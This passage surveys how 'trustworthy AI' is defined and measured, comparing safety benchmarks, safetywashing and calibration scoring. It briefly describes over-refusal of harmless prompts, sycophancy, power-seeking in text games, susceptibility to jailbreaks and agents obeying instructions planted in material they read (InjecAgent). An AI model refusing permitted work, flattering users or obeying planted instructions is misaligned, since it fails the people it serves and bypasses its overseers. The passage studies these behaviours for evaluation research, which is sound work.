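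NIST does suggest a rule for combining the parts when it writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this means that improving the privacy of a bank's program with poor fairness would not make the program more trustworthy, though it would raise an average of the scores. A trade-off between privacy and fairness could raise trustworthiness only by improving whichever was weaker.

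The people who wrote these lists plainly did not regard trustworthiness as one trait, so the lists are a poor explanation for any reader who does. Researchers may still work as though the parts were separable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) names five central aims of the field (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and sound uncertainty estimates) and argues that studying each in isolation misses how they affect one another. On this account, the common label has done too little to bring the parts together, whereas critics of umbrella terms usually complain that they lump different things together.

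### Whether software can be trustworthy

All these lists presuppose that a machine can deserve trust, which some philosophers deny. They draw on the distinction between trust and mere reliance that Annette Baier made in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, so they can betray us as well as disappoint us. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied only on his routine.

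The case against calling software trustworthy adds a second premise, that a program has no goodwill toward anyone. If both premises hold, people can rely on a program but cannot trust it in Baier's sense, so calling it trustworthy is a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the EU expert group, drew this conclusion in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry. He also warned that robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at unethical conduct.

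The group's draft lends some support to the remark about marketing. The group writes that an ethical approach will win users' trust and speed the uptake of AI, and it hopes to develop "a unique brand of AI" in Europe. But a commercial motive does not make the requirements empty, because a company that wants customers to trust its software may have good reason to improve it.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from evidence that they will do what one needs. AI can meet this condition, but Ryan argues that this amounts only to reliance. The affective account requires the trusted party to act from goodwill, and the normative account requires it to be answerable for letting people down. AI can meet neither requirement, so Ryan concludes that nobody can properly trust it. He fears that calling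 AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

One reply keeps Baier's distinction and applies "trust" to institutions. Bran Knowles and John Richards argued in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that members of the public seldom examine individual AI systems, but can trust the rules and organisations that keep those systems in check. Passengers similarly board aircraft without having inspected the engines. The EU draft allows for this reading, since it counts trust in laws and in how companies and public bodies govern AI as parts of "trust in AI". The reply meets the objection about goodwill if an institution can have something like goodwill, or at least be held to account. But if people are trusting the institution, testing a model can supply only a small part of the evidence they need. They also need to know how the company handles complaints and whether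 regulators can stop it.

Another reply is that trust does not require goodwill. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a person who accepts some risk because they expect a system to keep to a particular "contract", such as staying accurate on a certain kind of X-ray. The trust is warranted if it results from the system's real ability to keep that contract, and unwarranted if it results from something else, such as a friendly voice. In a related view, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) defines trust in an AI agent in terms of delegating work to it without supervision.

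Ryan could answer that this is still reliance. The disagreement is then partly about a word, and "dependable" could replace "trustworthy" in the 1999 definition without loss, because the definition mentions expectations but not goodwill. The second reply has the advantage of making clear what to test, because a contract specifies a task and a standard. A system can keep one contract and break another, so on this view calling it "trustworthy" is incomplete without saying which contract it keeps.

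Still, some researchers apply the human meaning of trustworthiness to software. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* that most of the papers they reviewed build on a model of trust within organisations, in which the trusted party has ability, benevolence and integrity. One of those papers warned that looking for benevolence in technology treats the technology as a person.

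### What researchers study under the word

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues looked for definitions in 68 papers on language models whose abstracts used "trust" or a related word. They found 18, some of them only implied, though a number of the other papers were behind paywalls. One definition concerned whether a model can withstand hostile conditions in use, and another whether it avoids false answers when it lacks evidence. A third described a reader's belief that a statement is accurate, which is a fact about the reader. A model could easily meet the second definition and fail the first if it admitted ignorance when it should but still gave in to a jailbreak.

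There is a larger gap between the official lists and the work of AI ethicists. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading conferences, AIES and FAccT. The researchers screened 235 articles containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43, excluding surveys and articles that discussed the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. They recorded which qualities from the ISO/IEC standard each of the 43 mentioned.

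| Quality | Papers, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 21 |
| Accountability; explainability | 12 |
| Controllability | 5 |
| Resilience; robustness; security | 4 each |
| Safety; reliability; usability | 3 each |
| Provenance | 2 |

All four official lists include safety, but it appears in only three papers. Mehrotra and colleagues ask whether safety is too vague a concept for researchers to establish whether a system is safe, and whether it makes sense to study trustworthiness without safety.

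The choice of conferences accounts for some of this pattern. FAccT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, and researchers who work on resistance to attack usually publish elsewhere. The counts therefore show what two communities mean by trustworthiness and cannot be read as a share of all AI research. They also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When three reviewers independently classified a quarter of the papers, their agreement was initially 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after two months of discussion.

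The review also found that researchers often measured people's trust in a system instead of the system's trustworthiness. Some gave people questionnaires about how much they trusted a system, or counted how often they accepted its answers. Others measured trustworthiness more directly, for example by the system's error rates. Trust and trustworthiness can move in opposite directions. A chatbot that gives wrong answers with great confidence might persuade more people to accept them, which would raise its score on a measure of trust.

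Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the claims about trustworthiness in 34 of the 43 papers. Five of the other nine used surveys. Mehrotra and colleagues also saw no correct way to combine measurements, because nobody knows how much trustworthiness a given score for accuracy or explainability represents. They ask developers who publish a composite score to explain why they chose its parts and how they weighted them. They doubt that sellers will volunteer signs of weakness in their products, because doing so would reduce sales.

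### From lists to benchmarks

The benchmarks *DecodingTrust* (2023) and *TrustLLM* (2024) each turned trustworthiness into a collection of tests for language models. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but later work has taken a similar approach.

*DecodingTrust* compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight "perspectives": toxicity, stereotypes, adversarial inputs, unfamiliar kinds of data, misleading worked examples in the prompt, privacy, fairness, and machine ethics, which here meant recognising immoral conduct. Three of the eight are forms of robustness, and none corresponds to transparency, accountability or human oversight.

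On standard benchmarks, GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy of the two. But it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, whether the researchers put them in the user's message or in the developer's standing instructions to the model. They suggested that this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, following instructions precisely made GPT-4 both a better assistant and easier to misuse.

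The fairness results showed a similar reversal. GPT-4 predicted more accurately than GPT-3.5 when the test data were balanced between demographic groups, but its predictions were less fair when the data were unbalanced. Which model deserved more trust therefore depended on how it was used. A company whose own staff wrote every prompt had reason to prefer GPT-4, while one that opened its chatbot to the public also had to consider the jailbreaks.

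*TrustLLM* began with eight principles: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tested 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets, and left out transparency and accountability because it had no suitable test for them. Researchers can prompt a model to find out whether it repeats a stereotype, but prompting cannot reveal what data the company declined to disclose or who will compensate a person the model has harmed.

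*TrustLLM* also found conflicts within safety. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts. A benchmark that counted only refusals of dangerous requests would have rewarded this caution.

The benchmarks and the conference papers thus use one word for largely different work. The papers in the scoping review mentioned transparency more often than any other quality, but neither benchmark tests it. Robustness appeared in 4 of the 43 papers but accounts for three of the eight perspectives in *DecodingTrust*. This is some evidence that ease of measurement decides what goes into a benchmark, though a benchmark can hardly include what nobody knows how to score. It also suggests that a field's methods shape its research more than the label does, since people who build automatic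 tests and people who study institutions each took up a part of "trustworthiness" that suited their skills.

NIST's *Measure*, a guide to applying its framework, asks organisations to document any characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. *TrustLLM* similarly names the two principles it left untested. This precaution works only if the explanation appears alongside the scores. Someone who sees a ranking of models by "trustworthiness" in a news story or an advertisement is unlikely to learn that accountability was not measured.

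Later work has widened the range of models tested or surveyed more than the range of qualities. TrustGen, which Huang and colleagues introduced in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), generates new test cases instead of relying on a fixed set, and covers models that make or interpret images as well as language models. The 2025 survey of trustworthiness in reasoning mentioned earlier covers truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, all of which *TrustLLM* had tested. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* does not have "trustworthy" in its title but covers many of the same subjects, including bias, security, privacy and explainability.

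NIST is also revising the framework that contains its seven characteristics. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* announced plans for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, the kind of system that worried the 1999 committee. This version will keep the existing characteristics but adapt them to the setting, with more emphasis on predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and safe failure. Sheh and Stanley also plan to reconcile the definitions of key terms, because AI and infrastructure specialists do not always use them in the same way.

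## Whether safety benchmarks with the same label agree

Safety appears on every official list of what makes AI trustworthy, but researchers define it differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which shaped the field's early technical work, dealt with accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". That definition excludes a criminal's deliberate use of a well-designed system. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". They treated robustness as part of safety, whereas the European list puts the two side by side.

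Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. On this view, work on biased lending programs and leaked medical records belongs to AI safety as much as work on systems that might escape human control. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field often reserves the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Even this definition leaves out some questions, such as who may legitimately hold power over others through AI.

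The word "safety" covers so much that nobody should expect every safety test to give the same result. It is fairer to check whether tests agree within narrower groups, such as tests of bias or tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### How Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured. Seventeen fell under four capability labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 fell under seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (recognising harmful text), ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

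Some of these groups are still quite mixed. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both a test of knowledge useful for making weapons and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not rely on, leaving 48. Four of the eight barely separated the best models from the middling ones. Scores on the other four depended more on formatting an answer correctly than on knowing it. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

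To compare two benchmarks, Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Using ranks avoids having to decide whether 70% on one test is as good as 70% on another.

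### Agreement within and between labels

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks with the same label ranked them much less consistently, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Pairs of benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero. A developer who chose a model for its high score on one bias test could therefore have picked one that did no better than average on another.

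Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well as those with the same label, except where summarisation was involved. These labels therefore risk the jangle fallacy, whereas the safety labels risk the jingle fallacy because tests that share a name give different results. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could produce the same pattern.

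Overall rankings can hide differences on individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to each question on 37 benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the strength of some trait in the model and b is the difficulty of the question. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals b and a 73% chance when θ is 1 higher than b.

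For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted those answers better. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, the second θ should improve the predictions only slightly.

They measured prediction quality by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that the formula gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where both are held-back answers from the same benchmark. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

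Among benchmarks with the same label, using two traits instead of one raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. In 1,000 pairwise comparisons, the second trait would put about 12 more pairs in the right order for capability and about 32 more for safety. Both gains are small, probably because much of the prediction comes from question difficulty, which both versions include. But the gain for safety is nearly three times as large, which supports the result from the rankings.

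The same method gave a gain of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. A single trait therefore described the mixed pairs at least as well as the reasoning pairs. The largest gain for any pair of labels was 0.062, for refusal and over-refusal, which tend to rank models in opposite orders.

The two methods sometimes disagree. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, have a rank correlation of 0.57, which looks like moderate agreement. But modeling the two with separate traits raised AUC by 0.063, far more than for most pairs, which suggests that they measure different things. Desai and colleagues treat neither method as decisive in such cases.

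The main results hold for newer models as well as older ones. Desai and colleagues split the models at a release date of October 2024 and repeated the analysis on each group. The gap between capability and safety labels in benchmark agreement was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones.

### The influence of a test's design

Two benchmarks can agree because they measure the same thing or because they measure different things in the same way. Some bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which lets researchers compare the two explanations. If "gender bias" were a stable quality of a model, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between different categories on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between the same category on different benchmarks.

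Benchmarks also differ in how they score answers. Some use multiple choice, some compare a written answer with a fixed solution, and some have another language model judge it. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a statistical model predicted how closely each pair agreed from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for label. When the analysis distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell slightly below zero.

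This second result is weaker evidence than the comparison of gender and race scores. Language models judged the answers on all but one of the refusal benchmarks in the analysis and on none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the refusal label from the effect of the format. The exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. Replacing the default judge with a different language model, where possible, hardly changed the results.

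A scoring rule can also make a benchmark measure something its label does not mention. One fairness test in *DecodingTrust* gives a model a person's age, education, race, sex and other details and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on demographic parity, which compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group. A model that knows more about how incomes differ between groups may therefore show larger gaps and look less fair.

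Desai and colleagues found that this test correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than it did with other bias benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation was 0.14 higher with knowledge than with bias (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). They chose to study this test more closely after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the interval may overstate how certain the result is. BBQ, a widely used bias test, was more closely related to reasoning, as earlier research had suggested.

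The safety benchmark OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, did well by this method. It was much more closely related to other over-refusal tests than to any of the three capability labels Desai and colleagues tried.

### What weak agreement can mean

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Weak agreement may only mean that a concept has many parts, as the Apgar score does. It may also only mean that the researchers grouped together tests with different aims, since the designers often described their tests vaguely.

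Whether that defence works depends on how designers define their concepts. For *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts record how each paper defined its subject. About 78% of the papers gave a definition, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. The review covers language-model benchmarks of every kind and notes that alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts, such as harmlessness.

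Designers described their concept as a composite of several parts in 61% of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%. Most benchmarks are therefore more like an index than a test of one trait. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately, since two composites with the same name can contain different parts or weight them differently.

Few designers seem to check whether their benchmark agrees with others that share its label. Only 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

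### Safety tests for agents

Safety benchmarks for AI agents also disagree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. W was 0.10, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance would predict.

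*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and decides whether each was safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

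| Model | R-Judge: harmless records judged harmless | InjecAgent: planted instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks. The three tests also put models in different roles, and recognising danger in someone else's conduct is a different skill from behaving safely. Wang and colleagues did not expect the scores to match, and they argue that a buyer cannot substitute one for another.

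R-Judge's usual score, F1, can be misleading even for its own task. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would be right 52.7% of the time and catch every unsafe record, giving it an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

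Small samples can create apparent conflicts between benchmarks as well as hide real ones. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Li and colleagues tested only 12 models, so similar caution applies to their results.

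Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests did agree. Models that completed fewer harmful tasks in AgentHarm also gave less help when asked forbidden questions with a jailbreak. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for their scores on two knowledge tests, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The result suggests that tests of the same failure type can agree despite different designs. However, the refusal benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared often agreed only weakly, even though they concern much the same failure.

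*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, found no shared protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that testers apply consistently, even to leading models, so there is no common test to settle disagreements between benchmarks. Organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Tests under the same label could also agree and still miss the same dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, using a definition of safety as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. It sorts them by whether safety testers already knew about a risk and whether anyone understood it.

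| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers watch for it and understand it | 170 | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts |
| Testers expect it but do not fully understand it | 33 | New jailbreaks found by automated search |
| Researchers have documented it, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | Distribution shift |
| Nobody has foreseen it | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

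The first row is large partly because a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, is well suited to known problems, and nobody can write questions about a danger they have not imagined. The third row is more surprising, since researchers already know how to test for distribution shift. Such tests mostly remain in the literature on robustness, even though a medical program that fails on pictures from a new clinic can hurt people.

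Yu and colleagues' search may exaggerate this separation. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and at least one word from a list that included "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "adversarial", but not "robustness" or "distribution shift". The search would have missed a paper that tested an X-ray program at new hospitals if its title and abstract used none of the listed words. The count of five therefore reflects how seldom such work uses the vocabulary of safety, and is weak evidence of how much of it exists.

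Li and colleagues found a similar gap among 40 safety benchmarks for agents. Seven partly covered robustness and reliability, but none was mainly about them. None was designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request. Rabanser and colleagues ran that test, as described earlier, but presented it as part of reliability, so someone who looked only under "safety" could conclude that nobody had run it.

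Most of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed also simplify the harm they measure. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Under a simple pass rate, a rude remark and working instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. A model could then get a better safety score by making fewer rude remarks while giving out weapon instructions as often as before.

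Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns. This is a reasonable way to find what kinds of test exist, but it is less reliable for estimating how common each kind is. A majority of 170 out of 210 is unlikely to disappear in a larger sample, but the counts of five and two could easily change.

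## How gains in capability are counted as gains in safety

Safety benchmarks that give conflicting results may still correlate strongly with general ability. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour and found that, on average, the scores correlated slightly more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability scores than with scores under other safety labels. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and announce the higher score as progress on safety.

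In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They contrast AI with ordinary computing, where people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. They suggest that safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety work, and some researchers hope to please grantmakers.

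### From twelve tests to one capability score

Ren and colleagues started with a table with a row for each language model and a column for each of 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, to make scores on easy and hard tests comparable.

They then reduced each row to one number, using the table's first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test, then

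capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

If there were only two tests and they correlated at 0.6, they would have equal weights, and the single score would capture 80% of the variation between models. The score from the 12 real tests captured 70.8% of the variation between 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability score. They call the result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so 80% means 0.8. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college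 entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%.

They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, which gave them a check that did not depend on the choice of ability tests. Where no published figure existed, they estimated the computation as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of word fragments in the training text. The results mostly agreed with those based on ability tests.

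About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations describe that generation.

### Labels that cover both kinds of test

The high and low correlations often fell under the same label.

| Label | Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another, on items people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
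| Adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A | Name the object in unaltered but difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Three sets of jailbreaks | Avoid helping with harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Adversarial robustness | Gradient attacks on images | Name the object after an attacker has altered the pixels | −41.8% |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
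| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without harming others or seeking power | −49.9% |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

A company that wanted to show progress on adversarial robustness could thus have chosen ANLI and reported a better score for almost any more capable model, but it could not have done the same with jailbreak tests. For the image tests, capability means accuracy on ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. Among 63 classifiers trained to resist attack, the more accurate ones tended to do better on ImageNet-A but worse under gradient attacks.

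Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed collections of hard examples are more prone to this problem than attacks that adapt to the model. ANLI's questions were written to fool the best models of their day, and may be ordinary questions for a later model. But the jailbreaks in the table were also prepared in advance and tried on every model, so this distinction is not the full explanation. The tests also define failure differently. A model fails on ANLI by giving a wrong answer, which ability helps it avoid, but it fails under a jailbreak by giving harmful help, which a more capable model may be better at giving.

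Adding disturbances to a test did not always make its scores less correlated with capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, and adds typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions. For AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, the correlation was 45.8%.

In machine ethics, the split seems to lie between knowing what is right and acting on it. A model could answer ethics questions correctly and still flatter its users. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction tentatively, because they had only three tests and think correlations with capability should be measured, not predicted from plausible arguments. They also list arguments for and against research on each topic. Their argument for treating adversarial robustness as separate from capability is that it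 concerns rare cases rather than average ones, and this applies to ANLI as well as to jailbreaks.

A gain in capability could also raise one safety score and lower another. The WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge useful in making biological or chemical weapons or in attacking computers, and rates models as safer the less they know. Scores on its three parts had correlations with capability of between −81.1% and −87.5%. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 on safety because only GPT-5 can help to design a weapon.

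### Two formulas for calibration

Calibration shows most clearly how a score can come to track ability, because the reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose that a model gives some of its answers with confidence c, and that a share a of those answers are right. The Brier score penalises each answer by the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c², so the average cost is

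a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second, the refinement term, does not contain c, so better calibration does not reduce it. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. RMS calibration error leaves out the refinement term. It is the square root of the first term's average over all levels of confidence.

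Here are two imaginary models, each of which always reports the same confidence. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Confidence | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.1275 | 0.1375 | 0.10 |

Suppose model A's stated confidence exactly matches its accuracy, while model B is overconfident by ten points but answers more questions correctly. B can still get the better Brier score, because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

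Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects, chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while their RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Anyone who ranked these models by Brier score and called the result calibration would mostly be ranking them by accuracy.

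The Brier score remains useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same. As noted earlier, a model that is nearly always wrong can get a perfect RMS calibration error if its confidence is equally low. A reader therefore also needs the accuracy, reported as a separate number.

The choice of scoring formula also matters for agent benchmarks. R-Judge, described earlier, asks a model to sort records of agents' conduct into safe and unsafe. In the 2026 comparison of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues calculated two scores from the same R-Judge answers by 20 models. The average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

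### What BBQ accuracy measures

The bias test BBQ has had a similar history, with more effect on what companies publish. Its multiple-choice questions are about people from nine kinds of social group, such as age, race and religion. Some questions come with too little information to answer. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. Other versions add a fact that settles the question.

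*BBQ* (2021), which introduced the test, uses the versions with too little information to measure how strongly a model's answers reflect stereotypes, and the versions with enough information to test whether a stereotype can override a stated fact. With enough information, models were up to 3.4 points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one.

*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test for the Philippines, explains that high accuracy on the informative versions indicates good comprehension, while low accuracy need not indicate bias, because the wrong answers may go against the stereotype as often as with it. In the 2024 data, capability had a correlation of 76.8% with scores on the informative versions and −37.3% with scores on the ambiguous versions.

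BBQ's designers also supplied a bias score. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, gives the formulas:

bias with enough information = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

bias with too little information = (1 − accuracy) × the same quantity

Among answers that name someone, stereotyping is rated 0 when stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers balance, and 1 when every answer is stereotyped. The bias score is this value multiplied by the share of ambiguous questions on which the model names someone. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions, answers "unknown" to 60 and names someone in the other 40, choosing the stereotyped person 30 times. Its bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A second model answers "unknown" to 95 and picks the stereotyped person in the other five. Its bias score is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which counts as four times better even though every person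 it named fit the stereotype.

That verdict is reasonable if the aim is to count stereotyped answers, since the second model gave 5 and the first gave 30. It is a poor guide to what the second model would do without an "unknown" option, such as when writing a story. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared BBQ results with bias in model-written text. The two were unrelated in English, and in Korean, models that did better on BBQ showed slightly more bias in their own writing.

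Desai and colleagues applied the same check to BBQ accuracy as to the income test from *DecodingTrust*. BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so "reasoning" would be the better label. They had chosen this comparison in advance because earlier research had linked BBQ to reasoning. The gap was no smaller among newer models, at 0.18 for those released from October 2024 onward and 0.12 for older ones.

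The bias benchmarks give such inconsistent results that almost any of them might look out of place in the group. Still, the result fits the example of Maria and John. A model that reasons badly may guess "John" without associating men with strength, and better reasoning would correct the answer.

Several recent announcements nevertheless use BBQ accuracy to measure bias. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Desai and colleagues list no bias benchmark for the other eight. Readers who wanted to know whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less biased than the model before it therefore had only a score that tends to rise with reasoning ability.

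### Controls that later users dropped

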